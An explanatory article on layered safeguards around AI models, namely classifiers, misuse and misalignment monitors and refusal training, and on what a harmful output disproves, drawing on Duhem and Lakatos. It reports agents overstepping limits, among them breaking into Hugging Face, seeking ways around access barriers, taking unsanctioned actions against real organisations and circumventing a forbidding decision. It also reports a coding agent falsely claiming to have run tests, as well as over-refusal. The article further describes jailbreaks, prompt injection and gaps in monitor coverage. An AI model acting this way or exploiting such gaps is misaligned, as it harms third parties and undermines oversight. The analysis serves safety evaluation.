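# Output classifiers and moderation layers: what each safeguard around an AI model claims, and what a harmful output disproves

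## The parts of a layered deployment

An output classifier is a program that checks what an AI model has written, usually before the user sees it. It is one of several safeguards that AI companies build around their models. Others check the user's account, screen the incoming request, monitor the model while it works, or review old conversations for signs of abuse. Each safeguard is a layer, and a product that runs a trained model inside several of them is a layered deployment. The model counts as a layer too, because its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests.

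Layering makes failures harder to interpret. If a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a weapon, the model may be misaligned, meaning that training did not give it the behaviour its developer intended, but a classifier that should have caught the answer also failed. If the classifier does block the answer, people outside the company may never learn that the model wrote it. Whether a harmful output counts against the model, the classifier or only the two taken together depends on what the developer claimed for each.

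Screening began largely as a separate service. OpenAI's 2022 moderation endpoint took text from an outside programmer's application and returned scores for categories such as hate and violence, and the programmer decided what to do with them. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, records that by mid-2025 developers were using a wider range of tools inside their own products, from content filters to purpose-trained classifiers. In 2026 OpenAI added classifiers that use a model's internal computations as well as its text.

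### Classifiers, thresholds and jailbreaks

A classifier sorts content into categories, as a spam filter does with email. Most classifiers in AI products are themselves machine-learning models. Engineers train them on examples of harmful and harmless text so that they can give any new text a score, say from 0 to 1, for how strongly it resembles the harmful examples. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it or sends it on for a closer check.

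A classifier can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of the harmful content it is meant to catch that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless content it blocks. Suppose a model writes 10 harmful answers and 1,000 harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier blocks 7 of the harmful answers and 5 of the harmless ones, so the miss rate is 30% and the false-positive rate is 0.5%. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5 without retraining the classifier, it blocks 9 harmful answers and 40 harmless ones. The miss rate falls to 10%, but the false-positive rate rises to 4%. Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so the developer needs a better classifier to reduce both rates at once.

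A jailbreak is an input designed to make a system give help that its safeguards exist to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each one. People use "jailbreak" both for inputs that get past the model's refusal training and for inputs that get past the whole product, including its classifiers. The two uses are easy to confuse, but a prompt can get past the refusal training and still fail to get past the whole product.

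### The path of a request

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how the parts fit together. Most of the details here come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that sets out the model's tests and safeguards. They describe Astra at launch, and OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for a newer release. A user might ask Astra why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. That user could be a vaccine researcher or someone planning to cause harm, and OpenAI lists this kind of troubleshooting among the "dual-use" help that it restricts for ordinary users.

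The first layer consists of account-level controls, which operate outside the model. OpenAI runs one programme for vetted life-sciences organisations and another for security researchers, and their members can get help that the general public cannot. OpenAI still monitors these members and blocks the most dangerous categories for them. It applies stricter treatment than normal to some other accounts, such as those it assesses as higher risk or those whose users it knows or predicts to be under 18.

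The next layer screens the conversation. OpenAI describes a misuse monitor with two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that checks only whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Only conversations on those topics, such as the virus question, should go on to the second tier, a specially trained language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The safety reasoner matches the response against a list of threat categories and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk one. Flagging a question therefore doesn't always block it, and may only lead to closer scrutiny of the answer. For image generation, OpenAI instead checks every text and image that goes into the generator and blocks generation if any of them violates policy.

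The request then reaches the model along with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company running the product places ahead of the user's words. Some safeguards exist only in this text. When Astra works as an agent (a model that takes actions, such as clicking through a website), OpenAI gives it a confirmation policy that sets out when it must stop for the user's approval, for example before certain purchases. Anyone who controls the prompt can rewrite such a safeguard in minutes, but it works only as far as the model follows it, and models learn to follow instructions in training.

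Refusal training is in the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI trained Astra not to produce disallowed biological, chemical or cyber content, and part of that training used jailbreak attempts. It also trained in a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it can enable in higher-risk settings. The cautious behaviour is in the weights, but the decision to use it comes from outside them, so two people could send the same virus question to the same weights and one might get an answer while the other gets a refusal.

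Another set of classifiers can act while Astra writes. To produce each word, a model computes large arrays of numbers called activations, and an activation classifier checks them for patterns that tend to accompany harmful content. When it detects one, the system pauses the output to the user and a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms the content is harmful, generation ends; otherwise, the output resumes. OpenAI reserves these classifiers for higher-risk uses and has to train and tune them anew for every model, because activation patterns differ between models.

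In addition to the misuse monitor, which is meant for users who want something harmful, a misalignment monitor checks whether the model itself goes beyond what its user asked, for example by deleting files or moving sensitive data without permission. It processes the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning text that the model generates before and between actions). It runs asynchronously, so the agent keeps working during the check. If the monitor detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation, though OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can happen before it steps in.

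The last chance to withhold an answer comes after the model has generated it. For text, the safety reasoner judges the response. For images, OpenAI checks the finished image and blocks it if it violates policy.

After that, only later review remains. When an account crosses certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human one. It may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, remove access to the biology or cyber capabilities, or ban the account. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI posted two days before the release, also mentions a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for new jailbreak findings.

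A real-time block stops an answer before it reaches the user, but it makes users wait and can use only what the conversation has shown so far. Later review cannot take an answer back, but it can compare many conversations. This matters because, as OpenAI notes in its threat modelling for cyber misuse, a user can split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products.

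### Who can change each part, and how fast

The speeds below are estimates from what each change involves, and OpenAI is not their source.

| Part | Where it is | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks, trusted access | Outside the model | The company running the service | At once for a setting; longer if it has to vet someone |
| Input and output screening | Outside the model | The company running the service | At once for a threshold; longer to retrain a classifier |
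| System prompt | In the prompt | The company, or an outside developer for their own application | Minutes |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Whoever holds the weights | Slowest: more training, then new tests |
| Stricter refusal boundary | In the weights, with the switch outside | The model's developer | Slow to train, quick to switch on |
| Activation classifiers | Outside the weights, but fitted to one model | The model's developer | At once for a threshold; retraining for each new model |
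| Misalignment monitor | Outside the model | The model's developer | At once for a threshold; longer to redesign |
| Later review and bans | Outside the model | The company running the service | A ban is immediate once the review is done |

The Frontier Model Forum makes much the same distinction. It separates methods that change the model or its training, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or teaching refusals, from methods that detect misuse or control access. The distinction matters most when a developer publishes its model's weights. Anyone who downloads them gets a model with refusal training but none of the outside layers, and can also retrain it. When the developer keeps the weights and sells access instead, it controls everything listed in the table except the prompts its customers write.

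Developers do revise these settings. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after its tests showed weaker resistance to jailbreaks. A finding about "the model" can therefore go out of date even if the product name stays the same.

### The same model with different layers

Astra reaches people through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, and APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to the model. These did not all have the same safeguards at launch. OpenAI ran the misalignment monitor in ChatGPT, Codex and its Responses API, but not on Astra in the Chat Completions API. Its reason was that Chat Completions does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. This is a sensible reason to think the danger is smaller there, since much of what the monitor looks for is an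 agent reasoning its way into an unauthorised action. But the exclusion fits poorly with the overview of the same card, where OpenAI says it added the monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment. Someone who read only the overview could easily assume that the monitor also covered Chat Completions.

The misuse monitor is a separate system with two tiers, a topic classifier and a safety reasoner, which OpenAI describes as applying to all conversations. The virus question would therefore still go through both in Chat Completions. Chat Completions lacks the layer for unauthorised behaviour by the model.

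What the misalignment monitor can do depends on where it runs. In ChatGPT or Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and let the task continue, but in the API, according to OpenAI, the task stops. When requests to the Responses API carry no lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can still check them one at a time and alert the customer, but it cannot join them into a single history or pause the conversation automatically. By November 2026, OpenAI said its monitoring covered "most" internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

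Layers also vary between models that share a family name. OpenAI adapted the safeguards for the three GPT-5.6 models to what each model could do. The smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, launched with the GPT-5.6 generation's safeguards rather than Astra's.

### Three kinds of claim

A developer that ships all this is making several safety claims at once, and they need separate names.

A model claim describes what the trained model does when no outside filter acts on it. An example is "Astra refuses to troubleshoot the virus experiment for a user who has announced an intent to harm people, with every classifier switched off." Any such claim should also mention the system prompt, which is not a filter but can still change the answer. OpenAI ran its tests for deceptive behaviour without the standard developer prompt used in its products, so it tested a model with fewer instructions than the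 one ChatGPT users get.

A classifier claim is about how much harmful content of a stated kind a classifier catches and how often it raises false alarms. An invented example is "The biology monitor blocks at least 95% of answers that give practical help with a restricted pathogen, and no more than 1 in 1,000 ordinary biology answers." Without the limit on false alarms, the claim would be nearly worthless, because a classifier that blocks every answer would satisfy it.

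A system claim describes what reaches the user when every layer is running. OpenAI makes one when it says that classifiers and its other production safeguards make it "much more difficult for users to jailbreak and obtain harmful assistance". If Astra answers the virus question and the safety reasoner blocks the answer, the system has worked even though the model did not refuse. A system claim has to specify which product or API it covers, because Astra had fewer safeguards in the Chat Completions API than in ChatGPT.

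## What each layer is claimed to do, and what a harmful output refutes

Suppose a developer says its product does not give users instructions for growing a restricted pathogen, and then a user gets them. The output alone may not show what the developer got wrong. Philosophers of science studied a similar problem in physics, where a failed prediction can also have several explanations. Their answer fits some layered deployments much better than others.

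### Duhem's argument

In the early 1900s, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that physicists cannot test a hypothesis by itself. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other premises, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions, such as a theory of how the measuring instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the physicist still has to work out which.

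One of his examples comes from optics. Franz Neumann held that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, two beams meeting in a certain way should produce light and dark bands. He ran the experiment, found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the average kinetic energy of the vibrations determines the light's brightness. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's hypothesis by using the average potential energy instead. The missing bands therefore counted against the combination of premises, and Wiener chose to reject Neumann's hypothesis rather than one of the others.

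The reasoning has this form:

- The theory and the auxiliary assumptions together imply a prediction.
- The prediction is false.
- So the theory is false, or at least one auxiliary assumption is false, or both.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body, while a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. An AI developer can often work like the watchmaker by switching off the classifiers and testing the model alone, as OpenAI does in its jailbreak tests. People outside the company can usually examine only the whole product.

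W. V. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), took the argument much further. He held that experience tests the whole of science together, including mathematics and logic, and that people can keep any statement if they change enough of the others. They could even dismiss an unwelcome observation as a hallucination. Duhem's position differs from Quine's, although philosophers often speak of the Duhem–Quine thesis. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Adolf Grünbaum and others misread Duhem as claiming that people can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else.

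The difference between Quine's and Duhem's views matters for safety claims. A developer could defend "our model never gives weapons instructions" indefinitely by calling every screenshot a forgery. On Quine's view this is not contradictory, although he thought practical considerations should guide what people revise. Duhem held only that the evidence does not by itself show where the error lies, and he added that an opinion can be completely unreasonable without breaking any rule of logic.

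### When either layer would be enough

Let H stand for one kind of harmful content, such as step-by-step instructions for growing that pathogen. Suppose the developer makes two universal claims. The model claim is that the model never produces H. The classifier claim is that the classifier catches and blocks every H.

If the model claim is true, no H reaches the user, however poor the classifier is. If the classifier claim is true, no H reaches the user, however badly the model behaves. Each claim implies the same prediction without help from the other, and this gives the argument a different form from Duhem's:

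- If the model never produces H, no H reaches the user.
- If the classifier catches every H, no H reaches the user.
- H has reached the user.
- So the model has produced H, and the classifier has failed to catch it.

Wiener could shift the blame from one premise to another because he needed all of them to predict the bands. But a developer that has made both universal claims cannot defend its claim about the model by saying the classifier should have caught the answer, because the claim was already false once the model wrote it.

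Each claim still has auxiliary assumptions of its own. The classifier claim assumes that the classifier was running in the product the user had. If it was switched off, the output refutes the model claim and leaves the classifier untested. Testing either claim also requires someone to judge whether the text is H, and that judgement can be wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards for OpenAI and used a jury of AI models to identify answers that were not open refusals but still gave no real help. If such a jury mistakes a useless answer for a useful one, the answer will appear to refute both claims when it refutes neither. Duhem similarly argued that a thermometer reading means something only to a person who accepts the theory behind the instrument.

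### The four cases

One model and one output classifier give four possible combinations. The table assumes that the developer has made both universal claims and that everyone agrees on what counts as H.

| Model | Classifier | What this refutes | What an outside user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Passes the refusal | Nothing | A refusal |
| Refuses | Blocks the refusal | Any claim that the classifier never blocks harmless text | A block |
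| Produces H | Blocks H | The model claim | A block |
| Produces H | Passes H | The model claim, the classifier claim and the system claim | H |

The user sees a block in two of the cases: when the classifier catches harmful output from the model, and when it flags harmless output by mistake. A block alone therefore doesn't show whether the model behaved well. The user may not even be able to tell a block from a refusal, because some products could show the same message for both. If a filter stopped the request before it reached the model, the model did nothing.

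In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Imre Lakatos (1968) imagined astronomers using a radio telescope to track bodies orbiting a distant star and finding positions that conflict with the best theory of gravity. They would probably blame the theory of gravity, but they could just as well blame the theory of radio optics they used to turn the signals into positions. Lakatos called the theory that investigators take for granted the "touchstone" theory, and held that they have to decide which theory that is. Similarly, whether someone takes a classifier's block as evidence of model misbehavior or as a false alarm depends on whether they trust the classifier or the model. The developer can settle the matter by reading the blocked text, which the user never sees.

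Developers have reason to count a correct block as a failure of the model, even though nobody was harmed. OpenAI writes that it wants future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger its misalignment monitoring. By that standard, the model falls short whenever the monitor correctly stops an agent.

When the model refuses and the classifier passes the refusal, the classifier had nothing harmful to catch, so the case provides no information about its miss rate. This is easy to mistake for a success by both. A developer whose model almost always refuses harmful requests could run its product for months and learn very little about whether the classifier works.

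Outsiders see harmful answers only when the classifier has missed them. Suppose a model writes 100 harmful answers and the classifier catches 95. The five that get through may end up as screenshots on social media. People who see only these screenshots might conclude that the classifier is useless, because it failed in every one. They might also think that the model rarely misbehaves, because they have seen only five of its 100 harmful answers.

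### When only one layer is at fault

The two layers are redundant only for content that both are supposed to stop. Developers sometimes give them different jobs, and then a harmful output may refute the claim about one layer but not the other.

OpenAI's misuse monitor restricts some dual-use help "beyond the refusal behaviors trained into our models". In biology and chemistry, this includes answering the earlier question about a failing virus experiment, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. In cybersecurity, it includes large-scale searches for software flaws by AI agents, and chaining several exploits together, unless the user belongs to the trusted-access programme. If an ordinary user asks Astra for such help and gets it, the model may have done what OpenAI trained it to do. The monitor should have stopped the answer, so only the claim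 about the classifier has failed.

Which layers have failed can depend on the account that receives the text. If a life-sciences organisation approved for this work receives the answer to the virus question, no layer has failed. If an ordinary user receives it, the monitor has failed. If OpenAI has switched on Astra's stricter refusal boundary for the account, the model should have refused as well, so both have failed. OpenAI also trains Astra to refuse some high-risk dual-use biology for everyone, so assigning blame requires knowing where the ordinary boundary lies.

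By contrast, when no classifier covers the content, a harmful output refutes only the claim about the model. The two-tier misuse monitor covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but OpenAI also tests whether jailbreaks can make Astra assist with violence. If one does, the answer refutes only the model claim, unless some other filter covers violence. The same is true when a coding agent reports running tests it never ran, because the message contains nothing that a filter for dangerous subjects would block.

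In one real incident, the product's classifiers were not at fault. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI says later tests indicate that the safeguards it was then using in its products would have prevented the break-in, which implies that those safeguards were not protecting the evaluation. The incident therefore counts against the models' behaviour and against the isolation of the test environment, which OpenAI has since strengthened. It neither refutes nor supports the claim about what the product safeguards would have done. The only evidence for that claim comes from the later tests.

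### Ten deliveries in a thousand attempts

Developers seldom make universal claims about their current models. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any deep-learning model, and it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in its cyber jailbreak test. A refusal rate below 100% already allows for failures, so one successful jailbreak cannot refute it. Testers need to find more failures than would be plausible at that rate to cast doubt on it.

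Once the claims are about rates, Duhem's problem returns. Suppose a developer makes these three claims about attempts to get H out of its product:

- The model produces H in at most 2% of attempts.
- The classifier misses at most 5% of H.
- The two layers fail independently, so the classifier is no more likely to miss the H that this model writes than any other H.

Together, the three claims imply that H gets through in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). Testers make 1,000 attempts and receive H ten times. If all three claims were true, the chance of receiving it ten or more times would be at most about 1 in 9 million. At least one claim is almost certainly false, but the count alone doesn't show which. The table gives three possible explanations.

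| What is really true | H produced | H blocked | H delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails in 20% of attempts, and the other two claims hold | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| The classifier misses 50% of all H, and the other two claims hold | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Both rates are as claimed, but the classifier misses 50% of the H that this model writes | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The developer can check for a weak model by counting the blocked answers. If there are about 190, the model failed far more often than claimed. If there are about ten, the claim about the model looks sound, and either the classifier is weak or the layers' failures are not independent. Both explanations produce the same counts, so the developer has to test the classifier on other examples of H. If it misses half of those too, it is a poor classifier. If it catches 95% of them, the layers have a correlated failure, meaning they tend to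 fail on the same inputs.

Ten deliveries are compatible with both single-layer claims. A model that fails in 2% of attempts produces H about 20 times in 1,000, and without independence the classifier might miss any number of those 20. The two rates alone therefore support a promise that at most 2% of attempts will succeed. The promise of 0.1% is 20 times stronger only because of the assumption of independence.

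Fifty deliveries, however, would refute the model claim for practical purposes, whatever the classifier had done. The model must have written every answer that was delivered, so it would have failed at least 50 times when the claim allowed for about 20.

Developers can try to make independence more likely. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This is sensible because two layers that learn from the same examples may share the same gaps. But a user who hides the purpose of a request well enough could still mislead both layers, and only a joint test can show how often they fail together.

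The figure of 1 in 9 million assumes that the 1,000 attempts were independent trials and fell within the scope of the claims. If the testers found one working jailbreak and used it ten times, it is much less surprising that ten harmful outputs got through. If the developer's 2% referred to ordinary users and the testers were specialists with a week to prepare, a higher rate would not contradict it.

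With so many premises, finding one of them sound does not show that another is false. Duhem made this point about an experiment by Léon Foucault, who found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. The physicist François Arago had expected such a test to decide whether light was a stream of particles or a wave in a medium. Duhem replied that the experiment could not prove the wave theory, because light might be something else, and James Clerk Maxwell had shown that it could be an electrical disturbance. Similarly, an investigator who clears the classifier after ten deliveries cannot conclude that the model is at fault, because the fault may lie in the independence assumption, the design of the test or the judge who decided what counted as H.

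### Three claims about the model

"The model is safe" can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each of them.

A safety claim can be about the refusal policy, meaning which requests the model declines and which it helps with when people ask openly. A model refutes this claim if it gives prohibited instructions to someone who asks for them plainly. In OpenAI's tests on biology prompts, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for answering severe requests safely and 0.978 for not refusing benign ones. Some of these prompts came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, so the evaluation doesn't test only open requests. The policy itself can also be bad. If a developer trains its model to help with something dangerous, the model follows the policy when it helps, and the fault is in the developer's choice.

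A claim about a model's safety training can be a claim about robustness, meaning that the model keeps refusing when someone tries to get around that training. Such a claim is incomplete unless it specifies how hard the attacker tries. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker converses with the model, adjusts to its answers and makes several attempts. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. This standard is demanding because a model that withstands 99% of single attempts would withstand 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

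A safety claim can also be about the model's alignment when no one is attacking it. The danger is that the model deceives its user or exceeds its authority. OpenAI tests this by giving models office tasks in which they run into a barrier, such as a message denying access. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that the stakes in this test were mostly low and that it had switched off outside controls, many of which would probably have stopped the attempts. The 19% therefore measures the model without those controls, and the rate of such behaviour in the finished product could be much lower.

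A model can do well on one of these claims and badly on another. For example, of OpenAI's two smaller GPT-6 models, Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreak prompts and Sol refused 79.8%. But in a test where a second model had forbidden an action, Luna sometimes tried to get around the decision and Sol never did. The comparison is only suggestive, because Sol was more robust to the biology jailbreaks, and OpenAI says that Luna's higher scores may partly reflect a tendency to refuse too much. Still, nobody could have predicted from the cyber jailbreak scores which model would respect the decision.

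### Does a jailbreak count against alignment?

A jailbroken answer clearly counts against a model's robustness, but it is harder to say whether it also counts against the claim that the model is aligned when no one is attacking it.

The alignment claim seems to be worded to cover only how a model behaves when it is not under attack, so a successful attack does not contradict it. Misuse and misalignment are also different threats, and OpenAI monitors for them separately. When a user falsely claims to be a vaccine researcher, the harmful intent is the user's, and the model may be giving the help that its developer would want a real researcher to have. A weaker argument for keeping the two apart is that, if every deep-learning model has universal jailbreaks, counting them against alignment would make every model misaligned. It is weaker because alignment can come in degrees, and a model that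 is easier to jailbreak could count as less aligned.

However, developers do intend their models to refuse under attack, and train them to do so. If misalignment means that training failed to produce the behaviour the developer intended, every jailbroken answer is an example of misalignment. OpenAI's account of its alignment training includes teaching the model to recognise and resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page.

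A jailbreak can also be evidence of what the model has learned. Suppose a model refuses an openly harmful request but complies when the user adds a line of random characters. The characters don't hide the harmful purpose, so the model's refusals must depend on something besides the purpose. Such a model might also comply when an ordinary user phrases a harmful request in an unusual way. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers it had not used in training, and takes Astra's improvement as promising evidence that robustness carries over to new situations. By the same reasoning, failure against unfamiliar attackers is evidence that the training did not generalise.

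For agents, it isn't always clear what counts as an attack. In one test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a message board filled with instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI reports this result under alignment but prompt injection under robustness, even though both tests involve malicious instructions from someone other than the user. There is some reason to separate them, since agents could fail the message-board test only by choosing to engage with the board when their task did not call for it. But another developer could reasonably report the same result as a failure of robustness.

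A jailbroken answer is best treated as possible evidence against the claim about unattacked behaviour, never as a refutation of it. The strength of that evidence depends on what the attack did. Testers can start by sending the same request without the attack. If the model still answers, the jailbreak was unnecessary and the refusal policy has failed. If the model answers only when the user tells a convincing lie about who they are, there is little reason to doubt its alignment. There is more reason if it complies when the harmful purpose is obvious, especially if its chain of thought shows that it recognised the harm.

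### Narrowing a claim after a failure

Suppose the user who got the pathogen instructions had written the request in a simple cipher, and the developer replied that its claim never covered jailbreaks. Whether this reply is fair depends on how the developer identifies a jailbreak. If it counts any input that gets the model to produce H as a jailbreak, no output could refute its claim, because every instance of H would be an exception.

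Duhem's contemporary Édouard Le Roy argued that no experiment could contradict the law that a freely falling body accelerates at a constant rate, because a body that accelerates unevenly is by definition not falling freely. Duhem agreed that physicists would normally blame something like air resistance before they gave up the law, and he thought this reasonable, because such corrections had worked many times before. But he denied that this put the law beyond all challenge. Physicists had long treated it as certain that light travels in straight lines, and they eventually gave that up.

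Air resistance is a respectable excuse because a physicist can check it separately, for instance by dropping the same body in a vacuum. The developer can meet the same standard by excluding inputs that it can recognise without looking at the result. It might say, "Our claim covers requests in ordinary language, not ciphers." This is narrower than the original claim, but a tester could still refute it by finding a request in ordinary language that produces a harmful output.

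Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims must be open to refutation, objected to rescuing a theory with assumptions invented for the purpose. As Lakatos summarises him, intellectual honesty means saying in advance what would make you give up your position. Lakatos thought a simple version of this rule was too strict. Scientists knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory of gravity, but they rejected the theory only when Einstein had a better one. Lakatos therefore distinguished between refuting a theory and rejecting it.

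Lakatos's alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes as a radical revision of Popper's criterion, lets scientists protect a theory by changing the assumptions around it. The change must make new predictions, and at least some of them must come true. For example, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory seemed to require, so astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and observers found Neptune there.

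The developer can try to pass the same test. Suppose it says the failure happened because its refusal training contained too few requests in cipher. Testers can then check the predictions that other unfamiliar ciphers will also work and that failures will become rarer after the developer adds ciphers to the training. If the developer instead excludes ciphers from its claim this month, role-play next month and poetry the month after, without making any new predictions, the claim covers only the attacks that have not worked yet.

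The difference between refuting and rejecting also applies to the developer, which may have good reasons to keep using a model after a universal claim about it has failed, just as physicists kept using Newton's theory. But the developer should stop making the claim, because customers may be relying on it.

A claim can also escape refutation because its scope is unclear. Duhem's example is the law of inertia, which says that an isolated body moves in a straight line at constant speed. The law has no definite meaning until someone specifies a reference frame. If observations contradict it relative to the earth, its defender can switch to the sun, and then to the stars. Similarly, a developer that says only "our AI is safe" can respond to a failure in the API by saying the claim was about the chat product, and to a failure in the chat product by saying it was about a newer version. To prevent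 this, the developer has to specify from the start which content, users, product version and attacker effort the claim covers.

Even an honest exclusion creates a risk in AI safety that it doesn't create in physics, because attackers, unlike falling bodies, seek out the excluded conditions. Once a developer announces that its claim about a model excludes ciphers, a sensible attacker will try ciphers. The narrower claim may be true and still give little protection unless another layer covers the excluded inputs.

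OpenAI has narrowed its own claims in both good and doubtful ways. Six days after releasing Astra, it added to the system card that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that Astra will behave reliably in other settings. That change is hard to object to, because it weakened a claim that favoured the company and didn't explain away someone else's counterexample.

OpenAI's claim about biological misuse is harder to assess. OpenAI says it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer, because it thinks someone trying to cause severe harm would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Its refusals, blocks and bans are therefore meant to create "meaningful friction". OpenAI set out this limit in the card it published at release, and the reasoning is plausible. One delivered answer therefore does not refute the system claim, and testers should look at how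 often an attacker can get help with several steps in a row. But OpenAI gives no number for how much friction is meaningful. If an attacker got through five steps in a month, OpenAI could call that month of work meaningful friction, and a critic could disagree.

Duhem thought that logic alone could not settle disputes like this, and that physicists had to rely on what he called good sense. He also warned that vanity makes people too lenient with their own system and too harsh on other people's, and that interests cloud their judgement. A developer that decides after a failure whether its own claim still stands has an interest in the answer. It could remove most of this problem by stating before release what failure rate would make it withdraw the claim, for example if testers with no more than 40 hours each obtain H in more than 3 of 1,000 attempts.

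## Testing the model with the filters switched off

A developer needs to measure the model alone if it wants to state in advance what failure rate would refute its claim about the model. Testing the finished product isn't enough, because the filters can keep the tester from seeing a complete answer to grade. Developers usually switch off the outside safeguards and send requests straight to the model. OpenAI tests jailbreaks this way, and Astra's system card warns that the results cover only "one layer of robustness in our safety stack".

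### Running the test

A filters-off test of a model's refusals has six steps:

1. Choose the checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training. Testers often get an early one, so the developer should repeat the main tests on the checkpoint it releases.
2. Switch off every safeguard outside the model, or let the classifiers run without the power to block anything. OpenAI used this "observation-only mode" for one of its Astra tests. It has the advantage that a single run can show both what the model did and what the classifiers would have flagged.
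3. Fix the system prompt and record it.
4. Send openly harmful requests, jailbreak attempts, and harmless requests on the same subjects to measure needless refusals.
5. Grade the answers against a written policy. If an AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions.
6. Report each rate with the number of requests and a confidence interval.

Testers can switch off the filters and still keep the isolation that confines an agent's actions to the test. In 2026, agents acted outside a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, AISI allowed live internet access so that the agents could download tools, and disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers to measure its underlying capability. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people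 or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved Sol.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

A static jailbreak test uses a fixed set of prompts. This makes it cheap to repeat and easy to run on several models. OpenAI generated its set with attacker models that it had told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. These are the shares of prompts that Sol and Astra refused, with 95% confidence intervals:

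| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) |
| Cyber | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |

The intervals for Sol and Astra are far apart in every row, so chance can't explain the differences. But the comparison is unfair to Sol because the attackers were trying to beat earlier models, which skewed the prompts toward ones those models had failed. OpenAI acknowledges this and says the older models' scores don't represent how they perform on real traffic. Astra's scores are more informative, particularly because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Astra's weakest result is in cybersecurity,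 the only area where OpenAI rates its capability as Critical.

The intervals also don't account for kinds of attack that the attackers never tried. The two in the cyber row are about as wide as a tester would get from 350 independent prompts, and they show how much the rate might change with another 350 prompts from the same attackers.

OpenAI's adaptive test partly fills that gap. The model has to withstand every attempt by an attacker that adjusts to its answers, so the test can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a fixed set.

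If each of n attempts independently succeeds with probability p, the model withstands them all with probability (1 − p)^n, so a small difference in p can have a large effect over many attempts. For example, OpenAI reports that average resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query with Astra. A model would withstand 100 independent attacks about 2% of the time at the lower rate and 81% of the time at the higher rate.

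Real attempts are not independent, and some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose two models each fail in 1% of attempts on average. The first has the same 1% risk on every request, so it would withstand 100 attempts on about 37% of requests. The second never fails on half of its requests and fails 2% of the time on the rest, so it would withstand 100 attempts on about 57%. Their average failure rates are the same, which is a good reason to plot the success rate against the number of attempts, as OpenAI does.

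The right number of attempts, n, depends on which attacker the developer's claim covers. With the filters off, nobody bans the account for repeated suspicious requests, so a test with a very large n may allow more attempts than a real user would get. However, an attacker with many accounts could get round a ban.

### Openly harmful and harmless requests

A model can be easy to jailbreak and still refuse most harmful requests that come without a jailbreak. In OpenAI's biology refusal test, Sol scored 0.943 out of 1 for answering severe requests safely. Yet it refused only 10.3% of the severe biology jailbreaks. The two tests use different measures, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main reason. Either score alone would mislead a reader about how reliably Sol refuses harmful biology requests.

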